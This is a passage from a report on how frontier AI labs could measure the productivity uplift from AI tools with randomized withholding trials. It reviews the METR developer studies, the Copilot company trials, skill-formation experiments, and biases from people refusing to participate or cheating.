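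The main weakness of randomizing people is that researchers differ greatly from one another. If one member of a pair is 1.5 times as fast as the other without AI, and AI makes both 1.5 times as fast, the pair will show an uplift of 1 when the slower one gets AI and 2.25 when the faster one does. Averaging over many pairs reduces this error, but a lab has a limited number of researchers. Fifteen of the sixteen studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees compared groups with and without access to a language model, and the median study had 110 participants. METR considered assigning each developer to a single condition and noted that this design has lower statistical power, so it is less likely to detect a real effect. It would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but METR expected it to worsen the selection of developers.

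The procedure for teams is the same, except that the lab pairs and draws whole teams and compares their progress towards milestones. The estimate then includes effects between colleagues, such as how quickly they answer each other's questions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way interference (any effect of one person's treatment on another's results) spreads, which favours randomizing teams when people share code all day. But 200 researchers in teams of eight make only 25 units, each with a different project. If an AI-free team's project collapses for reasons unrelated to its tools, it distorts about a twelfth of the evidence on working without AI. Managers can also pass coding work to a neighbouring team that still has agents, just as people randomized by day can postpone it until a day when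 they have AI.

### Loss of practice

Lost practice can inflate the measured uplift in all of these designs. Suppose a task took a researcher ten hours in 2021, and today it takes them four hours with AI and twelve without. The measured uplift is 3 (12/4), which combines a benefit of 2.5 compared with 2021 (10/4) and a factor of 1.2 from dependence (12/10). The lab would lose the full factor of 3 if its models went offline tomorrow, but random withholding alone cannot separate the benefit from the dependence.

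The size of the dependence is uncertain. The trial people are most likely to cite concerns learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 developers, 26 to each group, to work with or without an AI assistant on two short tasks in Trio, a Python library none of them had used. The assistant was a chatbot that could see their code and write a complete solution. Participants had at most 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

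The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The gap was widest on debugging questions. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.39). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, so the true time difference was probably somewhat larger.

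Results also varied with how people used the assistant. The four who handed all the coding to it were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the comparison between them is not randomized because people chose their own approach.

The trial shows that people who use AI to help with a new tool understand it less well minutes later. It doesn't show that practised researchers forget what they already know. Nobody tested the participants again later, and they were crowd workers, not AI researchers. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. This matters for frontier labs, where even senior staff keep having to learn new internal tools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*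 (2026) similarly classes a professional learning an unfamiliar library as someone whose skill is still forming. A researcher who has only ever worked on a codebase through agents may never have learned to work on it by hand, and would be slow without agents even if their older skills were intact.

A pilot for the same trial suggests that people who usually have AI may struggle with syntax when they work without it. Several participants without AI had trouble with ordinary syntax such as string formatting, though all of them used Python at least once a week, and the AI group was significantly faster. Shen and Tamkin then added syntax hints to the instructions, and in the main trial the difference in speed was no longer significant. The pilot had only twenty people, so chance may explain part of the change, and nobody knows whether these developers wrote better syntax before they had AI. Still,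 a lab can easily give people working without AI good reference material, so that forgotten syntax doesn't inflate the measured benefit of AI.

### A program for 200 researchers

For a research group of 200, the following scheme is a reasonable compromise. The unit is one person for one four-week block.

1. On the Friday before each block, every eligible researcher registers two pieces of work, with a result that would count as finishing each. Together they should take seven to ten working days by hand.
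2. On Monday morning a computer picks 20 people at random, balanced across types of job. For four weeks they work without agents, coding assistants, chatbots or AI search.
3. In the first week nobody in either group touches the registered work. From the second Monday everybody gives it priority.
4. A blinded rater decides when each result meets its standard. The lab compares how many working days people needed to finish both.

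Randomizing by person-block avoids the problems of overlapping hours and knowledge leaking between tasks that come with randomizing tasks, and it yields far more data than assigning people for long terms. With thirteen blocks a year, the lab gets 260 AI-free person-blocks, about 1.3 for each researcher, and withholds AI from 10% of research time. If 20 people went without AI for the whole year, the lab would learn about only those 20. Randomizing teams would leave too few units, though a lab that found heavy spillover between colleagues could randomly select whole teams on the same schedule.

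A four-week block allows one week of washout, then fifteen working days to finish at most ten days of registered work. The first week lets old agent jobs run out and gives people time to get used to working without AI. If a registered task is still open when an AI-free block ends, it stays AI-free until the researcher finishes it, so there is no reason to postpone it. For projects that run for months, only the next step enters the trial.

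The lab draws a new schedule each time, so nobody knows before Monday whether they will lose the tools. People who have just finished an AI-free block sit out the next draw, and the lab also leaves them out of the comparison because they will have a backlog of coding to catch up on. That leaves 180 eligible researchers, each with a one-in-nine chance of being picked, which is too low to be worth planning around. Picking half of them would make the range of uncertainty about 1.6 times narrower, but it would take the tools from 90 people at once.

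Shen and Tamkin's pilots are a reason to check compliance. In the first, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin finally solved the problem with screen recordings, but a lab can check the logs of its own tools, which is less intrusive.

The main outcome is working days because METR found that developers who run several agents at once cannot report their hours reliably. This measure misses any other work AI users get done while their agents run. To capture some of that work, the lab could add a second outcome by having a rater score the value of everything each person produced during the block. METR (2026) separated value from speed in a survey of AI use, defining value by what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

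Random assignment will give some researchers two AI-free blocks within a year. If they work faster in the second block than in the first, part of the slowdown in the first came from being out of practice at working without AI. The lab can then report a range for the uplift, and the second block gives the better estimate of how much AI helps researchers who are used to working without it.

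## What companies found when they randomized access to AI tools

Several companies have randomly chosen which employees would get an AI tool. The main trials all ended before 2025 and tested tools much weaker than today's, so their estimates are out of date. Their control groups are more useful than the estimates to a lab planning a withholding program, because they show how long a company can keep a tool from part of its staff and what goes wrong when it tries.

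Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of GitHub Copilot at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. All three used the 2022–2023 version, which suggested code as a developer typed. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside email, documents and meetings. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, describe how Google timed its engineers on a single programming task. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, report what happened when Procter & Gamble had staff develop product ideas with and without AI.

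| Company and dates | Tool | People and unit of randomization | Control group | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 1,746 developers, some drawn singly and most by team | Got access earlier than planned | 27% more pull requests among users (2% to 53%) |
| Accenture, July–Dec 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 320 developers, drawn singly | Got access after five months | 18% more among users (−19% to 55%) |
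| Unnamed manufacturer, Sept–Oct 2023 | GitHub Copilot | 3,054 developers, by team | Got access within about six weeks | 54% more among users (−30% to 138%) |
| 66 large firms, Sept 2023–Oct 2024 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 7,137 office workers, drawn singly | Six months without a licence, though some obtained one | 1.3 fewer hours of email a week among everyone offered it (0.9 to 1.7) |
| Google, June–July 2024 | Three AI coding features | 96 engineers, drawn singly | Switched the features off for one task | 21% less time on the task (40% less to 3% more) |
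| Procter & Gamble, May–July 2024 | Chat tool built on GPT-4 | 791 staff, singly or in pairs | One day without AI | Ideas from individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher |

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the shared codebase. In the first four rows, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. (A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random draw to the next.)

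### How the GitHub Copilot trials ended

In September 2022 Microsoft emailed an invitation to use Copilot to about half of the 1,746 developers in its trial and sent nothing to the control group. Only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. By then AI coding tools were becoming widely known, and developers in the control group had begun to ask for access. Cui and colleagues report that some of these developers' teams were building AI products. Microsoft lifted the restriction in April 2023, earlier than planned, and ten people in the control group had adopted Copilot before that date. The trial ran for about eight months, but Copilot use differed greatly between the two groups for only the last month or two.

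Accenture kept its control group for the full five months it had planned, and only one person in it adopted Copilot early. The company trained the developers it gave access to and asked managers to encourage them, so more than 60% were using the tool within a month or two. Accenture had abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 19,000 employees in April 2023, including 42% of the developers taking part. Among the 204 who remained, Copilot reduced pull requests by an estimated 39%, but the interval around that estimate also included a large increase.

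The manufacturer's managers would not postpone the rollout for long, so the company randomized the order in which teams got access. Some teams had the tool six weeks before others, but there was no lasting control group. This was the largest of the three trials, but it gave the least precise estimate.

Combining the three trials gives a 26% gain in weekly pull requests among developers who used Copilot, with an interval from 6% to 46%. Adding the abandoned trial lowers the gain to 21%. If pull requests stayed the same size, the 26% gain is an uplift of 1.26. The evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, while developers at Accenture compiled their code far more often and it failed to compile more often.

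Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random assignment, by comparing developers who had adopted Copilot with those who had not yet adopted it. A company could do roughly the same with its usage records alone. This method gave an estimated gain of 8% at Microsoft, compared with 27% from the randomized comparison, and 53% at Accenture, compared with 18%. The confidence intervals on the randomized estimates are wide enough that chance could explain both gaps. But if the gaps are real, selection bias made Copilot look less effective at Microsoft and more effective at Accenture, so a lab could not correct for it by discounting estimates from its own records by a fixed amount.

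### Delaying a new tool and removing a familiar one

Most of these trials delayed access to a new tool, so they compared beginners at using it with people working in their usual way. A lab that withholds AI tools is removing something familiar. The researchers who keep the tools are expert users, and the others have to return to a way of working they may not have used for a year.

The two designs can therefore give very different estimates for the same tool. In the earlier example of lost practice, a task took ten hours in 2021 and now takes four with AI and twelve without. Suppose someone new to the same tool would have needed seven hours. A trial that delayed the tool in 2021 would have found an uplift of 1.4 (10/7), and a trial that removed it today would find an uplift of 3 (12/4).

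Some evidence suggests that people new to AI tools gain less from them. In the non-randomized comparison, Copilot users submitted 2% more pull requests in their first three months with the tool and 11% more after that. The randomized estimates were too noisy to confirm the pattern.

How much a worker gains from AI also depends on colleagues. In the Microsoft 365 trial, workers saved time on email, which they could reorganise alone, but spent as long in meetings as before, although they used Copilot most in meetings. The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence. Dillon and colleagues think that meetings and the division of work change only when a whole organisation adapts. A frontier lab has probably already made some of these changes, so a researcher who loses AI today can also no longer work at the pace colleagues expect. A trial of delayed access would not measure that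 effect.

The earlier trials could also form control groups easily because the tool was scarce. At the time of the Microsoft 365 trial, each firm could buy only 300 licences, and the firms agreed to hand out at least 50 of them by lottery. Most employees would have gone without the tool anyway. In a lab where everyone already has agents, managers have to agree to take access away from some researchers.

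Google's trial did remove familiar tools, three AI features that were already available to every engineer at the company. One completed code as the engineer typed, another adjusted pasted code to fit its surroundings, and the third edited code in response to a written request. The organisers trained all the participants on the features, then told a randomly chosen half to switch them off. The task was to edit ten files, containing 474 lines of code, so that a made-up product would log its messages to Google's storage system. Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114.

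After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and hours spent coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%. That is an uplift of 1.27 in this report's terms, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.67, so the result is consistent with the features making no difference. The effect was statistically significant before the adjustment (*p* = 0.038) but not after it (*p* = 0.086).

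The design avoids several problems that a withholding program would have. The engineers did not bring code that an agent had written the week before, and they could not postpone the work until the features came back. But they lost the features for a few hours at most, on a task in which they had no stake, so the study is weak evidence about whether they would put up with four weeks without them on their own projects.

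Procter & Gamble's trial also briefly took AI away from many participants. About four in five of those who worked alone said they had access to ChatGPT at work. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, the company kept them from feeling disadvantaged in two ways. It told each person only that they would get a personalised version of the workshop, without mentioning the other conditions. It also chose separately, within each condition, the best proposals to send to business leaders, so people without AI never competed against people with it.

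A lab could not copy the first measure because its researchers would notice that their agents were gone. It could easily copy the second by having managers compare work from AI-free blocks only with other work from AI-free blocks, or leave that work out of performance reviews. Otherwise, a researcher assigned an AI-free block just before a promotion decision would have a strong reason to cheat.

### Being offered a tool and using it

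Companies randomized access to these tools, but employees decided whether to use them, so a trial can measure two effects. The effect of offering the tool, called the intention-to-treat effect, is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered it and everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. The effect of using the tool, called the local average treatment effect, is the average gain for those who used it because they were offered it.

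Comparing users with non-users would bring back selection bias, so the effect of use has to come from the random draw:

effect of use = effect of the offer / (share using the tool in the offered group − share using it in the control group).

Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, developers who were offered Copilot submitted 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. The estimated effect of using Copilot over the same weeks was 22%. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that the offer raised average use by only about 18 percentage points. At Accenture, which used training and managers to push people to sign up, the effect of the offer was 9.4% and the effect of use was 18.7%, so the gap in use between the two groups was about 50 points.

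The division adds no information. At Microsoft, the interval for the effect of the offer is −4% to 11% and the interval for the effect of use is −21% to 65%, so both include zero. (The table gives a narrower range for Microsoft because that estimate also uses data from later months and gives more weight to weeks when the two groups differed most in their use.) The formula also assumes that an offer has no effect on people who ignore it, and its result applies only to people who used the tool because of the offer.

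The estimated time saved per user depends heavily on who counts as a user. In the Microsoft 365 trial, offering people the tool saved them an average of 1.3 hours of email a week. About 90% of them tried it at least once, and counting all of those people as users gives a saving of about 1.4 hours. Counting only those who used it in more than half of the weeks gives 3.6 hours. In a revised version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues count the 80% who used the tool in the second half of the experiment and report a saving of two hours. The 3.6-hour estimate is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that occasional users saved nothing and attributes any time they did save to the regular users.

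Low use can hide a tool's value even in a large trial. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two tools that draft notes from a consultation, or to neither. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, and around 15% of those offered one never used it. One tool cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% (interval 1.8% to 17.2%), and the other had no detectable effect.

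A withholding program has the opposite problem. Nearly everybody at a frontier lab who has AI tools uses them, but some people in the withheld group may use AI when they aren't supposed to. Suppose a piece of research takes everyone twenty working days without AI and ten with it, but a quarter of the withheld group secretly uses AI. That group averages 17.5 days, so the lab measures an uplift of 1.75 instead of 2. If the lab can tell from its logs what share of the group broke the rule, it can correct the error with the formula, dividing the 7.5-day difference between the groups by 0.75 to get the true saving of ten days.

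The correction fails if the people who break the rule are those who need AI most. Suppose the quarter who broke it would have taken 40 days without AI. The true average without AI is then 25 days and the true uplift is 2.5, but the recorded times are the same as before, so the corrected estimate is still 2. The lab would learn the uplift only for people willing to go without AI. Partial use is a further problem, because a researcher who asks a chatbot two questions in a month uses AI far less than one who runs agents all night. The lab should therefore publish the plain comparison by assignment first, then the corrected one, along with how much AI the withheld group used.

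### Coding agents and AI labs

None of the company trials above tested coding agents. In late 2025, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described studies of how people work with them as "emerging but sparse". The closest evidence from inside a company is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which follows a software company with several hundred engineers over the two years around what the company called its "2×" mandate. The engineers used Cursor and later Claude Code, and the company did not limit licences or usage.

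That study has no random assignment, so it shares the main weakness of METR's assessment of Anthropic. A policy of unlimited access also explains why randomized evidence on agents is scarce. Companies ran lotteries for Copilot while they were still deciding whether to buy it, but withholding agents from a control group contradicts a policy that everyone should use them as much as possible.

None of these trials studied the research staff of an AI lab either. Google recruited software engineers from across the company who had worked there for at least a year and knew C++. Microsoft's participants built and tested ordinary software products. The only researchers in the trials worked at Procter & Gamble, on baby care, feminine care, grooming and oral care.

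### How far the results carry over to AI research

The size of these gains is a poor guide to what AI labs would see. Even among ordinary software companies, pull requests measure different things. Before the trial, developers submitted 0.13 pull requests a week at Accenture and 0.86 at Microsoft. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to Accenture's work on clients' live systems, where each change has to pass several stages of review. AI research differs from both. A change to a training script may take an hour to write and a week of computing to test, so faster coding would increase pull requests more than it would speed up results.

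Who gained most also varied between trials. The least experienced developers gained most in the Copilot trials, while at Google the more senior engineers seemed to gain more, although that difference could easily be chance. Freelancers who wrote a small web server with Copilot finished 56% faster, while experienced developers in METR's first trial took 19% longer on their own projects when they could use AI. Lobentanzer attributes the contrast to the tasks, since the freelancers had a short, self-contained exercise and METR's developers worked in large codebases they already knew. Researchers at frontier labs resemble METR's developers more than the freelancers, but they now have much stronger tools than those METR tested in early 2025.

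ANZ Bank ran a six-week experiment in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025). Set tasks like these are easy to time, but they call for caution because they lack the open-ended goals of real research.

Procter & Gamble's trial comes closest to such open-ended work. Participants spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit, either alone or in pairs of one R&D specialist and one commercial specialist. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had worked alone or used AI. Pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals without it, and individuals with AI did about as well as those pairs. AI mainly improved the ideas people came up with and did little to help them pick the best one.

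If the same were true of AI research, a lab would gain less from AI tools than the quality of its ideas suggests. Computing power limits how many ideas the lab can test, so choosing among them may matter more than having more of them. But the trial covered one day and measured quality, not speed, and its participants used a model from the GPT-4 generation. Current models may be much better at choosing ideas.

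The company that made the tool also often took part in measuring it, and this would largely be true at a frontier lab too. Microsoft owns GitHub, and several of its employees worked on the studies of both Copilots. Paradis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully remove the risk of bias from evaluating their own team's tools. Because the tools and the code were confidential, they could not test the tools on outsiders and would have found it difficult to hand the trial to another firm. A frontier lab would face the same restriction, with more money at stake. The organisers of the Copilot trials also did not register a plan in advance, so they were not bound to a particular outcome measure or end date.

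## People who refuse to work without AI, and the bias this causes

For its trials with open-source programmers, METR had to persuade people to work without AI tools they could otherwise use, which most of the company trials did not have to do. Within a year, so many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI that METR no longer trusted its own estimate.

### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use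 any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When it was prohibited, they could still use search engines. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their own hours.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without, at about two hours each. To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

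log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + error,

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the coin allowed AI and 0 if it did not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, which stands in for the task's difficulty. The proportional change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. It came out at +19%, with a 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39%. Tasks took longer with AI, so the uplift was 0.84. A plain comparison of average times would have given 34%, because the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

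Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, although it had actually slowed them down. Economists and machine-learning experts whom METR asked to predict the result expected cuts of 39% and 38%. Nate Rush told Davison, in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, that the study does not fully explain the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured result. Some developers said that tasks took less effort with AI, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, so perhaps work that feels easier also feels faster.

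Developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long (the correlation with actual times was about 0.6), and AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. So they misjudged how much AI helped overall but had some idea of where it helped most. This biases a trial that lets people choose their tasks, because they can leave out the ones where they expect AI to help most.

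The slowdown is not certain. The interval almost reaches zero, and a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at only 67% under weak prior assumptions. There is stronger evidence that developers' beliefs differed from the measured effect, since the 20% saving they reported lies far outside the interval.

Few people broke the rules. METR's reviewers labelled 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed and found AI use in 3, at least one of which looked accidental. METR also removed one developer for widespread cheating. Becker and colleagues suspected that heavy users of AI might have avoided the study, although nobody gave that reason during recruitment. After the study, one participant said they would probably not join another because they did not want to do half their work without AI.

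### The follow-up trial

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. Pay fell to $50 an hour. METR (2026) reported the results separately for the two groups. The last column of the table converts each change in time into an uplift.

| Group | Change in task time with AI (95% interval) | Uplift (95% interval) |
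|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| 10 returning developers, follow-up | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| 47 new developers, follow-up | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

METR thought that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, although these figures, taken at face value, suggest that AI tools gave most developers almost no benefit in late 2025. It called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

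METR's main reason was that the people and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even though METR was paying them to work on projects of their own choice. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

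Some developers also left tasks unfinished when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and those running several agents struggled to say how many hours a task had taken. METR judged both problems less severe than the refusals. The pay cut probably made refusal more common, but METR thinks higher expectations of AI contributed more. The trial can't separate the two effects, because the tools improved at the same time as pay fell.

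Most of these problems lower the measured uplift. The trial loses the people who expect the most from AI, the tasks on which it would save the most time, and the hardest of the tasks done by hand. METR therefore considers its estimate probably a lower bound. Other problems could raise or lower the estimate. For example, some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, including in how many tests they wrote.

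### How far the estimate can fall

Suppose half of a developer's tasks are bug fixes and half are new tools, and every task takes six hours by hand. AI speeds up bug fixes by a factor of 1.2, to five hours, and new tools by a factor of 5, to 1.2 hours. A hundred tasks would take 600 hours by hand and 310 with AI, an uplift of 1.94. But if the developer submits all fifty bug fixes and only five of the new tools to the trial, those tasks would take 330 hours by hand and 256 with AI, an uplift of 1.29.

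| New tools left out of the trial | Uplift from total hours | Uplift from average log times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.45 |
| Half | 1.61 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.37 | 1.52 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.37 |
| All | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The last column uses the same kind of average as METR's equation, which weights every task equally regardless of how long it takes with AI. Neither average removes the bias from missing tasks, and a larger trial would not remove it either. With ten thousand tasks, the developer's choices would still produce an estimate of 1.29, with a narrower interval around it.

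A standing program could tolerate a constant bias, but this one is likely to grow, because people have more reason to keep a task out of the trial as AI gets better at it. Suppose AI makes building new tools three times as fast this year, and developers leave half of those tools out of the trial. Next year it makes building them ten times as fast, and developers leave out 90%. The true uplift rises from 1.7 to 2.1, but the measured uplift falls from 1.5 to 1.3. A lab that relied on the measured figure would conclude that AI was helping its researchers less than before.

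Nobody knows how large the bias was in METR's follow-up. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, analysed the data that METR published. The speed-up was 6% over all tasks, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most had a speed-up of 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those present, which raised the overall estimate to about 20%. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large effects, and warns that it cannot truly correct for missing data. The method extrapolates only from tasks that people submitted, so it could not produce the tenfold uplift described by the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks.

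### Counting every task as assigned

Losing people or tasks after random assignment causes a similar bias. To limit it, a lab should analyze every person and task in the condition originally assigned, whatever happened next.

Comparing only finished tasks can understate the uplift from AI if people give up on hard tasks when they can't use it. For example, a lab might assign ten tasks to each condition. Five are easy and take six hours by hand or five with AI, and five are hard and take thirty hours by hand or six with AI. The true uplift is 180 hours without AI divided by 55 with it, or about 3.3. But people without AI finish the easy tasks and give up on every hard one after ten hours. If the lab compares only finished tasks, it finds an average of 6 hours without AI and 5.5 with it, an uplift of about 1.1.

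If the lab counts each abandoned task as taking the ten hours already spent on it, the figure rises to 1.45, which the lab can report as a minimum. It could also set a deadline in advance and compare the share of tasks finished by then, which here is half without AI and all with it. If people in both conditions finish more than half of their tasks by the deadline, the lab can compare median times, because the median does not depend on how long the slowest tasks would have taken.

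In METR's early-2025 trial, unfinished tasks had little effect on the result. Developers failed to finish seven tasks without AI and six with it, and AI slowed developers who had no such failures by 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because the work turned out to be too hard, and METR found no sign that they did so because AI was banned.

The same rule applies when people use AI on tasks assigned to the no-AI group, so those tasks should stay in that group. If people cheat mostly on hard tasks, moving those tasks to the AI group makes AI look slow, and deleting them leaves the no-AI group with its easier tasks. Keeping them in the no-AI group only pulls the estimated uplift towards 1, which the lab can partly correct using its logs. By this standard, METR made a small mistake in removing the developer who cheated, since someone who can't stop using AI may be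 among those who gain most from it, but the decision was defensible.

### When the employer runs the trial

A lab that tests its own staff can draw names from the staff list instead of asking for volunteers. If it makes participation a condition of the job, those keenest on AI have the same chance of selection as everyone else, though whether it may do so is a question of consent. The lab can also take tasks from the project plan. The four-week scheme for 200 researchers let people choose the two pieces of work they registered, so they could hold back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, as METR's developers did. They had less reason to do so, because their chance of losing AI was one in nine rather than one in two, but the lab could avoid this by drawing the two pieces at random from everything each researcher plans to do that month.

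Managers will ask for exemptions for people on urgent projects. If the lab grants exemptions before random assignment, exempt people are in neither group and the comparison stays fair, although it no longer covers urgent work. If it grants them afterwards, only people assigned to work without AI will ask, probably those who would lose most without it. The lab should then count them in the group they were assigned to when it analyzes the results, even though they have AI.

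An employer can require staff to take part but can't ensure that they follow the rules, because anyone with a phone and a private account can use AI without it appearing in the lab's logs. METR's 6% rate of cheating comes from paid volunteers who were recording their screens, so it is a poor guide to how often staff with deadlines would cheat. The rate in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, where a quarter or more of the participants broke the rule, may be closer to what a lab would see.

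Withholding AI can also change how hard people work. If researchers who resent the ban work 10% less hard, their tasks take 11% longer, and a true uplift of 2 looks like 2.2. Others may work late to keep up. A task that takes 160 hours by hand fills twenty eight-hour days, but only sixteen ten-hour days. If it takes ten days with AI, the uplift measured in days drops from 2 to 1.6, so the lab should record hours as well as days. Overtime seems the more likely response where staff worry about how they look without AI. Cawley (2026), in *Many developers are using AI just to show off to their boss*, reports that most developers fear losing their jobs if they don't use it. Cawley also reports that many use AI to impress their managers. If they do so wastefully, the group with AI will be slower than it could be.

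Staff at a frontier lab also know how the result will be used. If a high uplift could push the company over a threshold in its own safety policy, some of them might prefer a low result, and others might prefer a high one to show that their product works.

People can also resign. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports that many developers would choose unlimited access to AI over a 10% raise. A survey answer doesn't commit anyone to act, and losing AI for a month is much milder than losing it permanently, so mass resignations seem unlikely. But in a small group, even a few departures can distort the estimate. Suppose 2 of 20 people leave, the other 18 need 12 days on average, and colleagues with AI need 8. The uplift appears to be 1.5, but if the two who left would have needed 40 days each, the true figure is 1.85. The lab can't observe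 those 40 days, but it can publish the range of uplifts that results from plausible guesses.

A government ban on AI tools removes the choice of whether to enroll. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study estimating that a temporary regional restriction on access to language models reduced productivity by 6.4%, with effects that varied by experience. People could still evade the restriction, and the estimate probably averages heavy users together with people who hardly used the tools, so it is weak evidence about researchers who run agents all day.

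### METR's proposed remedies

METR has suggested several changes to its design, and the one most directly aimed at refusal is a shorter, more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay. People who would refuse to work without AI for two months may accept a few days. But they could easily postpone work until the trial ends, and a few days is too short for most research tasks.

Higher pay should bring in some of those who refuse, and a lab could easily afford it. The early-2025 trial covered about 490 hours of work, which comes to roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. But hourly pay does not reward speed, and METR avoided bonuses for finished tasks because they might lead developers to split tasks up or lower their standards. Lab researchers already have a salary, so a flat payment for each block without AI would make more sense. It would have to be large enough to matter to the people who value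 AI most, not just to the average participant.

Fixed tasks, which the organisers choose and give to everyone, prevent developers from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. But developers can still decline to take part, or quit after learning that they must work without AI. Organisers also have to choose tasks that somebody can finish without AI in the time allowed, which may exclude the work that AI has made possible. METR's pilot of November 2026 used a fixed task, but it avoided refusal only by giving everyone an AI model.

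Assigning AI access by person also prevents selection between tasks, but volunteers have more reason to refuse when they risk losing AI entirely. Refusal is less of a problem for an employer than for METR, because an employer does not have to rely on volunteers. The best design for a lab is probably to assign access by person, draw tasks from the existing plan, and pay those who go without AI. METR could do the last two, but it could not require anyone to accept the assignment.

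### What a survey can add

Surveys avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI. But they measure what people believe about AI's effects, and *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, found positive effects more often in developers' perceptions than in objective or statistically tested results. The review also counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five, so the perceived and objective results seldom describe the same thing.

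METR's early-2025 trial is a rare case in which the same people's uplift was both self-reported and measured. They believed it was 1.25, but it was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Applying that factor to the estimates by Anthropic staff would reduce their average from 12 to about 8. Nobody has tested whether the same factor holds for current tools or for lab researchers. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expects a larger error. Anthropic researchers reported a median uplift of 2 with Opus 4.6 and an average of 4 with Mythos, and he doubts the absolute size of these figures because the heaviest users are the most likely to answer.

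METR tried to ask better questions in a survey of 349 technical workers, which it ran between February and April 2026 and published in May. The median respondent reported that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected value to rise less than speed. The median respondent also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. Looking back, respondents believed that AI had helped them in the period when METR's trial found a slowdown, though the trial studied different people doing different work.

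Even the lower figures may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

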